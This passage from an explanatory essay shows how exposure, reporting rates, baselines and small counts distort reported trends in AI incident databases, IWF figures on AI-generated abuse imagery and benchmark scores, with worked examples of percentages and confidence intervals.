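# How denominators, baselines and reporting changes distort reported trends in AI capabilities and incidents

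## What a reported trend is made of

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of harms and near harms that AI systems have caused in the real world. Its editors compile it mainly from news reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the AI field, uses it as its main source on incidents. The report gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 129, or 55%.

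The number of recorded incidents certainly rose, but that doesn't show that AI systems became more harmful. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, a paper on testing AI for users of every age, present the same two figures, along with 149 for 2023, under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". The heading is accurate because it refers only to documented harm. But they interpret the rising curve as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. They may be right, but the curve would look the same if people had used AI more, or if journalists had written more about its failures.

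### Basic terms

Self-driving cars illustrate the terms well because both crashes and miles driven are countable. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles in a year and has 40 crashes. The numerator is the number of events counted, here 40 crashes. The denominator is the number of opportunities for the event, here 20 million miles. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives a rate. Miles driven are also a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. For a chatbot, exposure might be the number of conversations. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure over a stated period, so this fleet's rate is two crashes per million miles for the year.

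Now suppose that a record includes only 30 of the 40 crashes. Its reporting rate is 75%, and anyone who uses only that record will calculate 1.5 crashes per million miles instead of 2.

A baseline is what a figure is compared with. It can be an earlier figure for the same thing, such as the fleet's crash rate last year, or a figure for other people or systems, such as human drivers on the same roads. Writers often don't say which they mean, so "starting value" is a clearer name for the first and "comparison group" for the second. The AI Index figures have a starting value of 233 incidents and no comparison group. The absolute change is the difference in the figures' own units, 129 incidents. The relative change is that difference divided by the starting value, or 55%, which means the count grew to 1.55 times its starting value.

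### Three factors behind every count

A reported count is the product of three quantities:

reported count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

For the imaginary fleet, 20 million miles × 2 crashes per million miles × 0.75 of crashes recorded gives the 30 crashes on record. The equation holds by definition, because the miles and then the crashes cancel, so no data could refute it. It shows what else one has to know before reading a count as a measure of danger. Raw incident counts mix together the same three factors, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

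The reporting rate depends on whether someone notices the harm and connects it with an AI system, whether a journalist writes about it, and whether the story reaches the database. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those are submitted.

To get from counts to trends, write the equation once for each year and divide the later one by the earlier one. The growth factors then multiply:

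growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in harm per unit of exposure × growth in reporting rate

Undercounting distorts the trend only if the share of harms recorded changes. Williams and Scurrell call the incident figures severe underestimates, which is very likely true. But if the AIID caught one harm in a hundred in both years, or one in ten thousand in both years, the growth factor for reporting is 1 and the undercount has no effect on the 55%. Growth factors multiply, so growth of 20% in one factor and 30% in another makes 56%, not 50% (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56).

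The table applies this to the 1.55-fold rise. The first two columns are invented inputs, and the last two follow from them.

| Growth in use (assumed) | Growth in reporting rate (assumed) | Harm per use (implied) | Total harm (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | none | down 22% | up 55% |
| 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | no change | up 20% |
| none | none | up 55% | up 55% |
| 1.2-fold | down by a quarter | up 73% | up 107% |

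If use doubled and reporting held steady, harm per use fell by about 22%, to 1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78 of its earlier level. If use grew 1.2-fold and reporting 1.3-fold, those two factors account for the whole rise and harm per use did not change. If neither changed, harm per use rose by the full 55%. Reporting can also get worse, as in the last row. Stanford HAI notes that human review improves the AIID's records but slows additions, so a surge in new cases could reduce the share that editors add. The count would then understate the trend.

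All four rows produce exactly 233 incidents followed by 362, so the count cannot tell them apart.

The last two columns can also move in opposite directions. In the first row, each use became safer but total harm rose by more than half. Self-driving cars may be a real example. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the non-profit behind the AIID, described them as spreading more widely while getting safer per mile. Someone deciding whether to ride in one needs the rate per mile, while a hospital planning its emergency department needs the total.

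### The denominator problem

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (April 2026), Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University who has advised a project to classify AI incidents, considers what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. Systems might be failing more often, reporting or detection might have improved, or deployment might have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and Santoro argues that the data cannot distinguish between them without a denominator. Self-driving cars largely avoid this problem because regulators can see how many miles they drive. Nearly all of the largest US companies use hiring software, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions it shapes, and each of those decisions is an opportunity for harm.

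Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, since recorded cases of a disease can rise because of more infection, more testing or more attention. Abraham and colleagues describe how public-health agencies adjust for reporting delays and divide by the population exposed, while still expecting the data to be imperfect.

I only partly agree with Santoro. A denominator settles only one of the three factors. Perfect usage figures could show whether deployment caused a doubling in the count, but they couldn't distinguish worse systems from better reporting. A bare count also still has some value, because true harm cannot be lower than recorded harm. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a minimum for this reason.

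Dividing by a poorly chosen denominator can mislead as badly as using none. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, estimates that companies' spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025, which is more than fourfold. If exposure grew fourfold and reporting held steady, harm per use fell by 61%. That fall is as doubtful as the 55% rise, because spending is a poor measure of use when prices change, and many of the events in the AIID have little to do with business spending. For example, of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 27 under scams and impersonation and 18 under vehicles, robots and other physical systems.

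Total AI news coverage is another possible denominator. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), or AIM, automatically collects reports of incidents and hazards from news articles in multiple languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI, while the OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, but the share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices, so it is weak evidence about safety.

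### A case with estimated factors

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm and exposure separately for US chatbot users who sought support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, and estimated that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, harm per conversation fell by about 44%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from two to 12, partly because what the entries described had changed. The 12 included three safety tests and three accounts that each combined many cases.

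The 44% fall in harm per conversation depends mostly on the estimated share of bad replies. The estimates of harm and exposure use the same figures for users and conversations, which mostly cancel when harm is divided by exposure. Mengesha and colleagues derived the share of bad replies from OpenAI's published tests on difficult conversations. It was 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8%. They applied those shares to every company's chatbots, so if other companies improved more slowly, harm per conversation fell by less than 44%. Their model gives a weight of 59% to rising exposure with falling harm per use, 10% to a rise in harm per use without a fall in exposure, and 32% to no clear classification.

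### Capability figures

Claims that AI has become more capable have a similar structure. Most use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks on which AI models are scored. The numerator is the number of tasks solved, and the denominator is the number set. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by such scores or by people's votes. A capability tracker follows ability over time by combining or converting many test results. These claims have no reporting rate in the strict sense, but developers choose which results to publish. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers report scores on general ability, while most entries in its table of safety benchmarks are empty.

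The comparison group can change from one year to the next. A leaderboard from the company Vectara measures how often models insert false information when they summarise documents. The top models on it had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one edition of the AI Index and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. The second range came from a different set of models, so the increase doesn't show that quality declined.

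The test can change too. Another benchmark, AA-Omniscience, tests models on factual questions and reports "hallucination rates" of 22% to 94% across 26 models. Anyone who compared those with Vectara's rates would see a large apparent increase that came entirely from switching tests.

A reported trend also depends on the scale used to express it. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, it is correct to say either that accuracy rose by five percentage points or that errors halved. "Twice as good" therefore has no clear meaning unless the writer states which quantity is being compared.

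### Questions for checking a claim

The order matters, because each answer affects how to read the next.

1. **How many?** Get the counts behind the percentage, and the date of the data. The AIID keeps revising past years, so a total from an annual report may no longer match the database. Small counts also need a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, given chance variation and the assumptions of the method.

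2. **Counted how?** The AIID groups news reports of the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues, so confusing the two units inflates a figure more than fourfold.

3. **Reported how completely?** The question is really whether completeness changed. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects more media scrutiny, which points to a growth factor above 1 for reporting, but gave no number for it.

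4. **Out of what?** In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The first figure suggests stability and the second does not, and they have different denominators.

5. **Compared with what?** From a starting value of 233, the 2025 count is up 55%. From the 149 of 2023, it is up 143%.

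6. **On what scale?** "129 more incidents" and "55% more incidents" describe the same change. Neither is a rate, and turning them into one takes a figure for exposure that the count does not contain.

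## Turning a percentage back into counts

Every percentage change comes from two numbers, so the first step in checking a claim is to find them. "Up 50%" can describe a rise from two cases to three or from 200,000 to 300,000. Chance alone could easily explain the first rise but not the second.

### Relative change, absolute change and percentage points

Suppose a chatbot gave harmful replies in 4% of test conversations last year and 6% this year. In a test of 1,000 conversations, harmful replies would rise from 40 to 60. The absolute change is 20 more per 1,000, or two percentage points (the difference between the two percentages). The relative change is 50%, because 20 is half of 40. A writer who reports that harmful replies "rose 2%" has confused the two measures, since a 2% rise from 4% would give 4.08%.

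Large percentage increases are easier to read as multiples. Dividing the percentage by 100 and adding one gives the multiple, so a 100% rise is a doubling and a 900% rise is a tenfold increase. Forgetting to add one barely matters for a huge increase, but it makes a doubling look like no change. "Two times more" is best avoided because some readers take it to mean double and others triple.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures for 2025

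The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assess reports from the public and search for material themselves. Its January 2026 press release, *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026), announced a record year. That release and the charity's other publications contain four very different growth rates for the same year.

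| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed reports of all child sexual abuse imagery | 291,730 | 312,030 | +20,300 | +7% |
| Realistic AI images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | +966 | +14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +298 | +154% |
| Realistic AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | +3,427 | +26,362% |

The IWF later revised the last count to 3,443, which makes the rise 26,385%.

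All four growth rates are correct because they measure different things. The 7% is growth in the whole caseload, the figure that matters for deciding how many analysts to hire. Reports known to contain realistic AI imagery account for only 298 of the 20,300 additional reports, or about 1.5%. The true share may be higher because, as the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* explains, analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggests it.

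The amount of AI material the analysts assessed rose 14%, while the number of reports containing any rose 154%. One report can cover a web address with many images and videos on it. The number of reports grew faster because the average number of AI items per report fell from 37 to 16.

The 26,362% increase is for videos alone. Subtracting the videos from the combined totals leaves 7,050 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of 35%. The 14% rise in the combined total therefore reflects both this fall and a roughly 265-fold rise in videos. Developers released several open-source video models in 2025, and the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that people who had been making stills may have switched to video. Analysts have told the IWF that they see this happening, but the charity does not record such switches. The totals also depend on where analysts search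 and what the public reports.

The headlines were based on different rows. The IWF led with the videos in January. In March it used *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) to announce the 14% rise, and a month later The Independent put the 154% in its headline, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A headline saying that AI still images had fallen by a third would have been just as accurate but far more misleading.

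Analysts found 13 AI videos in one year and thousands in the next, a large rise however the figures are interpreted. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, AI videos made up 3,443 of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025, or about 5%.

### Finding a missing count

Many claims give a percentage and only one of the two counts. The IWF's March release gives the 8,029 items and the 14% rise, but no total for 2024. Dividing 8,029 by 1.14 gives about 7,043. Since 14% could be rounded from anything between 13.5% and 14.5%, the 2024 total should be between about 7,012 and 7,074. The IWF's figure for 2024 is 7,063, which is within that range.

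The same method works for multiples. The IWF says that AI videos in Category A, the most severe class in UK law, rose more than 550-fold, to 2,233 in 2025. Category B rose more than 120-fold, to about 1,020, and Category C more than 180-fold, to about 190. The only whole-number counts for 2024 that fit are four, eight and one, which add up to that year's total of 13 videos. So the "180-fold" rise starts from a single video, and the differences between the three multiples are very weak evidence about which category grew fastest.

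The two counts should cover the same kind of material. The IWF counted 245 AI reports in 2024, but 52 of them contained only imagery such as cartoons, which UK law treats separately. Comparing the 491 reports of realistic imagery in 2025 with all 245 would give a rise of 100% instead of 154%.

The periods also have to match. In October 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the IWF had assessed 6,310 AI still images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% comes from comparing six months with twelve. The monthly count rose from 376 to 1,052, or 2.8-fold, so the headline understated the increase. But 2025 was a low year for stills, and compared with the monthly average for 2024, the increase was about 1.8-fold.

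### The uncertainty in a count of 13

Nearly all the uncertainty in the percentage comes from the small starting count. If the analysts had found one more video in 2024, the rise to 3,443 would have been 24,493% instead of 26,385%. Adding three videos to the 2025 count moved the percentage by only 23 points.

Analysts usually calculate a confidence interval for a count with the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is then roughly the square root of the count. That is 3.6 for a count of 13, or 28% of the count, and 59 for a count of 3,443, or less than 2%.

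For a count of 13, the lower end of the 95% interval is the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or more events. The upper end is the average at which there would be a 2.5% chance of 13 or fewer. The interval is 6.9 to 22.2, or about 7 to 22. The spreadsheet formulas for the two ends are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 26)/2 and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 28)/2. For any other count *n* above zero, 26 becomes 2*n* and 28 becomes 2*n* + 2.

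The interval is for the underlying average that could have produced 13 videos in a year, given how the analysts were searching. The recorded count of 13 is not in doubt, but the interval doesn't account for videos the analysts missed.

Because the larger count is so precise, dividing 3,443 by each end of the interval for 13 gives a good approximate interval for the ratio, from 155-fold to about 500-fold. "More than a hundredfold" is therefore a safer description than a percentage with five digits.

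When neither count is very small, there is a more general formula. Calculate

factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/first count + 1/second count))

then divide the ratio by this factor for the lower limit and multiply by it for the upper one. For the rise from 193 reports to 491, the ratio is 2.54 and the factor is 1.18, so the interval runs from 2.15 to 3.0. In percentages, that is a rise of about 115% to 200%. The 7% rise in all confirmed reports has an interval of only 6.4% to 7.5%.

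All of these intervals are too narrow because items of abuse imagery aren't independent of one another. In the first half of 2025, the IWF found 1,286 AI videos on 210 webpages with AI material, according to The Japan Times. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that creators also make large sets of images of the same child. Finding one page can therefore add many items to the count.

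Suppose the 13 videos of 2024 came from four finds, an invented number. The Poisson interval for four is 1.1 to 10.2. At 3.25 videos per find, that is about 3.5 to 33 videos, which widens the interval for the ratio to between about 100-fold and nearly 1,000-fold. This interval is still too narrow, because it treats every find as the same size and the 2025 count as exact. As a rule of thumb, if items come in equal batches of *m*, the standard deviation grows by the square root of *m*. Batches of 16 would make it four times as large, and unequal batches with the same average would make it larger still. Counting finds instead of items removes much of the problem, so the 154% rise in reports deserves more weight when judging how widely AI material has spread.

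### How readers take relative figures

Most of the experimental evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons. The participants were health professionals and members of the public. Some saw a treatment's benefit expressed as a relative reduction in risk, and others saw the same benefit expressed as an absolute reduction.

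Akl and colleagues report their results in standard deviations of people's answers. The relative format made benefits seem larger, by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79), and more persuasive, by 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81). It made almost no difference to understanding, at 0.02, but the interval of −0.39 to 0.43 includes moderate effects in either direction. They rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

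In a later trial, described in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) worked with the BBC on a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, which ran on the BBC's website in March 2019. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other said that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 people to 9 in 100. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who chose to answer a survey at the end.

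Readers who had seen only the 50% did surprisingly well as a group, with median guesses of 17 and nine in 100 for the two risks. But individually, 97% of them got the figures wrong, and their guesses for the higher risk were off by 16 points on average. Readers of the absolute version, who only had to remember the number, were off by less than six points. They found the story just as interesting and easy to understand.

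The median was probably accurate because readers had a rough idea of how common the condition is, and Farmer and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for rare or obscure risks. Few people know even roughly how many AI abuse videos a hotline finds in a year, so a crowd that read only "26,362%" would be unlikely to guess 13. The sample was also older and better educated than the general public, and the story described a fall in risk, not a rise.

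Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 Brazilian dentists a made-up case in which four in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth. Treatment cut that to three, and adding antibiotics cut it to two. Among dentists who saw relative reductions, 69% greatly overestimated the benefit, compared with 45% of those who saw absolute numbers. Only 25% of the relative group and 31% of the absolute group got both answers right, a difference that chance could explain. A common mistake in the absolute group was to credit the treatment with saving 97 or 98 patients, when 96 would have been fine without it. Unlike in the Cochrane review, the absolute group rated the treatment as more effective than the relative group did.

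An absolute format can also make an effect look too small. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, general practitioners were asked to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. When told that it cut the risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% would take it, but only 18% would when told that it raised the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions fit a fall in risk from 2% to 1%. Similarly, a rise in a benchmark score from 98% to 99% can look small even though it halves the error rate.

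The best-known case outside the laboratory is the British pill scare. In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The doubling was a rise from one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues use the episode as a leading example in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*. In a Bristol survey, 12% of women stopped taking the pill immediately, according to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?*, an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales over the next year.

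This pill scare is a powerful illustration of the two formats, but it didn't test them against each other. Nobody knows how many women would have stopped taking the pill if the warning had said "one more in 7,000", and earlier pill scares had also led to unwanted pregnancies. A regulator may still have reason to warn people about a small individual risk, because one more case in 7,000 is about 143 more in every million users.

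### When relative change is the better measure

Absolute numbers aren't the right choice for every question. Farmer and colleagues give the example of unemployment, where "up by 18,000" can sound more alarming than "up by 0.1%". In the IWF's figures, the largest absolute change, 20,300 additional reports, is also the smallest relative change. Relative effects also tend to be more consistent from one group to another, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a study protocol on absolute risks in medical reviews. If a safety filter halves harmful replies among one company's users, "halved" is a better guess for another company than "20 fewer per 1,000", because the second company may have started from a different rate.

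The most important use for relative change is spotting a new harm while it is still small. The IWF's analysts first came across AI videos in early 2024. They recorded two in the first half of that year, so the full-year total of 13 leaves 11 for the second half. An increase of nine videos would look trivial beside a caseload of nearly 300,000 reports, but a 5.5-fold increase in six months is a good reason to look closer. However, relative changes are least certain when counts are this small. The Poisson interval for that ratio runs from 1.2 to about 50, and batches would widen it further, so the ratio could not justify a forecast.

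Relative change over short periods can also show when growth slows. Of the 3,443 AI videos counted in 2025, 1,286 were from the first half of the year, which leaves 2,157 for the second. The half-yearly counts for 2024 and 2025 were therefore 2, 11, 1,286 and 2,157. The count rose 117-fold between the second and third periods, but only 1.7-fold between the last two. The annual figure, a 265-fold increase, does not show this slowdown. Another 265-fold increase would mean more than 900,000 AI videos in a year, about 14 times the number of criminal videos of all kinds that the IWF assessed in 2025.

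## What incident databases record

AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories, so their totals depend on what journalists cover and on how editors or software turn articles into entries. The IWF's analysts, by contrast, look at the images and videos they count.

### From news story to AIID entry

In October 2025 a man in Ohio reportedly authorised $20,000 in charges because of a fake video of Elton John. The case is Incident 1384 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Several people had to act before it was counted, and a change in what any of them do can change the total even if the amount of harm stays the same.

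Incident databases record events that journalists have written about. Richards, Benn and Zilka point out in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that news outlets favour surprising or controversial events. If fake celebrity videos become too common to be news, coverage of them can fall while the losses they cause grow.

Someone then had to submit the article. Anyone can use the public form, but most who do send in only one report. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, and the next named person with 93. The count therefore depends heavily on where one person looks. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and suspected that this was partly because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports.

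Language also affects which incidents a database records. Almost all the reports that Richards and colleagues examined were in English. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents that the database had missed, and found a series of fake health adverts that used the faces of local doctors and celebrities. Six of them had appeared in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024, so they turned up in 2026 because of the new search, not because they were new.

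An editor also had to accept the case. The AIID lists two incident editors, so their time limits how many cases they can add. According to Atherton, they finished processing much of their initial backlog around November 2024, which left more time for new cases in 2025. That could explain part of the 55% rise from 2024 to 2025. In the three quarters from August 2025 to April 2026, the database grew by 101, 108 and 109 incidents. Such steady growth is consistent with a limit on editors' time, but a steady supply of news stories would produce the same pattern.

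The editors' rules also affect the count. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set", so the 2015 and 2025 counts may not use exactly the same definition.

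The AI Incident Database has always covered deliberate misuse, including cases where the AI system works properly, such as a scammer using a video generator. Its founders rejected the names "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those words leave out intended harms, according to the database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

### Grouping and dating

Because editors group reports by event, a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response adds a report but not an incident. If an editor misses that two articles describe the same event, the incident count is one too high until someone merges the entries.

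The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58 in the data that Richards and colleagues downloaded in March 2025. This number is a poor measure of press attention because it can depend on how long a submitter looks for articles. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out.

Editors date an incident by the day of the event if they know it. Otherwise they use the day when harm first occurred or, failing that, the date of a legal filing or first report. They use an article's publication date only as a last resort. An event from 2024 that an editor finds in 2026 therefore goes into the 2024 count, so the counts for past years keep growing.

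Adding the six Croatian and Bulgarian adverts to the AI Index's count for 2024 would raise it from 233 incidents to 239, and the increase to 362 in 2025 would be 51% instead of 55%. But Atherton added incidents from 2025 in the same batch, which would raise the percentage again. Recent years have also had less time for late additions, so a comparison made soon after a year ends tends to understate growth unless both years' counts were taken equally long after each year ended.

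### One victim or thousands

Each incident adds one to the total, however many people it harmed. The Ohio man's case is one incident, and so is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is hard to avoid. Nobody knows exactly when the harm from the Dutch algorithm began or ended, and editors could count the scandal as one incident or count each family separately. Journalists often make the choice for them, because an editor can't create a dozen proper entries from an article that describes a dozen crashes together without details of each. Some harms, such as those from a recommendation system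 that spreads election falsehoods, may be visible only across a whole population.

Counting every victim would create different problems. In January 2026 Booth cited an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image counted as an incident, one hour of Grok's output would be more than four times the total number of incidents in the AIID, and the annual trend would mostly reflect Grok's output that month.

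Editors can classify an event as a "variant" of a known incident when the system, causes and harms are much the same. They can also record a whole campaign and some of its individual events as separate incidents if both are useful. Recording both makes the database easier to search, but a total can then include the same harm twice.

The total also combines very different harms, so it can rise even while reports of some kinds of harm fall. According to Booth, researchers used a language model to sort AIID incidents by type and found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. The researchers had not fully validated the tool.

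### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software for the work that submitters and editors do at the AIID. The software groups the news articles it collects into entries and labels each entry as an incident or a hazard. AI generates the summaries and the reasons for the labels, and every page has a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

Automated, multilingual collection makes AIM much less dependent on editors' time and on English. Its peak month of 435 incidents exceeded the AIID's count for all of 2025. But its count can change if newspapers publish more articles about AI harms, if the OECD adds news sources, or if a software update changes how AIM groups or labels articles.

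Some entries describe a trend rather than an event. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) covers scams that cost people around the world $14 billion. The OECD's *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* (2026), which software created six days earlier, is based on experts' warnings that such scams would surge. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) followed in April. The three entries overlap, so AIM may count the same scams several times, while also counting thousands of victims as one entry.

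Old events can also reappear in new entries. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Political, Financial, and Reputational Harm Globally* (November 2025) includes business articles about deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or audio of real people). One article mentions a fraud that cost about $25 million, probably the theft from the engineering firm Arup in early 2024.

Stanford HAI notes that the AIID and AIM both show a sharp increase in recorded incidents. This is useful evidence, because the AIID's editors having more time to add incidents wouldn't explain AIM's growth. But both databases depend on the news, so both counts would also rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

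### A test against mandatory collision reports

Researchers can compare a news-based count of self-driving car incidents with a much more complete one. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report every collision, along with the miles driven, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.

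The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in 46 of the months. California recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that the series rise and fall in perfect proportion. A straight-line relationship with one series therefore accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Treating the months as independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.3, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Because news coverage often comes late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, with the AIID two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

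They then tried a less demanding comparison. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases for a type of harm, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". They assigned each month a phase based on the number of events and its recent trend, once using the AIID and once using the state's reports. The two phases matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). Chance alone would produce about eight matches (9.7%), given how often each phase appeared in each series.

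Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.062 is very low. The 46 months without an AIID incident, more than half the period, could never match the state's data, because they were all assigned to a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that never appears in that data. All 13 matches came from the other 39 months, so the AIID did a little better in months when it had an incident.

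The state's records and the AIID moved in opposite directions after Cruise, a self-driving car company, took its fleet off the road in October 2023 because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero. In the AIID, self-driving incidents were slightly more frequent in the following six months than in the previous six, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The increase was well within what chance could produce, but anyone who relied on the AIID would have missed the fall in Cruise's collisions.

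### Incidents per million miles

Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years, so the best estimate is that it roughly halved.

The p-value for this decline was 0.274. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.02, so the data are consistent with a large fall, no change or a modest rise.

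Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the trend isn't significant, but still take it as a sign that wider use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. They may well be right, but the test is too weak to show it. They also point out that the rate uses miles only from California but includes some incidents that happened elsewhere.

The mismatch in what the two sources record also affects the correlation. The paper's full set of 75 AIID incidents, which goes back to 2014, includes a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance system. California's collision reports would include neither. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing different kinds of events rather than from journalists missing crashes.

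These results can't be assumed to hold for deepfakes or chatbots. A few companies run most self-driving cars, and the AIID has so few incidents involving them that a single extra one can change a month's phase. It has far more deepfake incidents, and those counts might track real harm better, or worse if most victims never come forward. No mandatory record exists to check those counts against. The test also looks at monthly changes, and a database could miss those but still show the correct direction of the trend over several years.

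### A survey with a flatter trend

The AI Index and McKinsey surveyed business leaders about their own organisations, so their data does not come from news reports. The share reporting any AI incident stayed at 8% while the AIID's count rose by 55%.

The survey and the AIID don't necessarily contradict each other. A deepfake scam that takes a pensioner's money is not a company incident, and scams account for much of what the AIID records. The survey also excludes China, and business leaders may not know about every incident in their company.

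Stanford HAI nevertheless concludes that surveyed organisations reported more incidents, because those that had any tended to have more of them:

| Incidents per affected organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% |

The share of affected organisations with three or more incidents rose from 54% to 71%. But the share with ten or more fell, and those organisations have a large effect on the average. If we leave out the unknowns, put each group at its midpoint and assume exactly ten incidents for each organisation in the top group, the average rises slightly, from 4.1 to 4.2. If we assume 15 instead of ten, the average is 4.6 in both years. So the typical affected organisation reported more incidents, but the total may hardly have changed.

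These percentages may also be based on very few organisations. The 2025 percentages are consistent with a group of only 24, split into 7, 12, 3 and 2. If the group was that small, chance could explain much of the shift.

### How a blog post became a study

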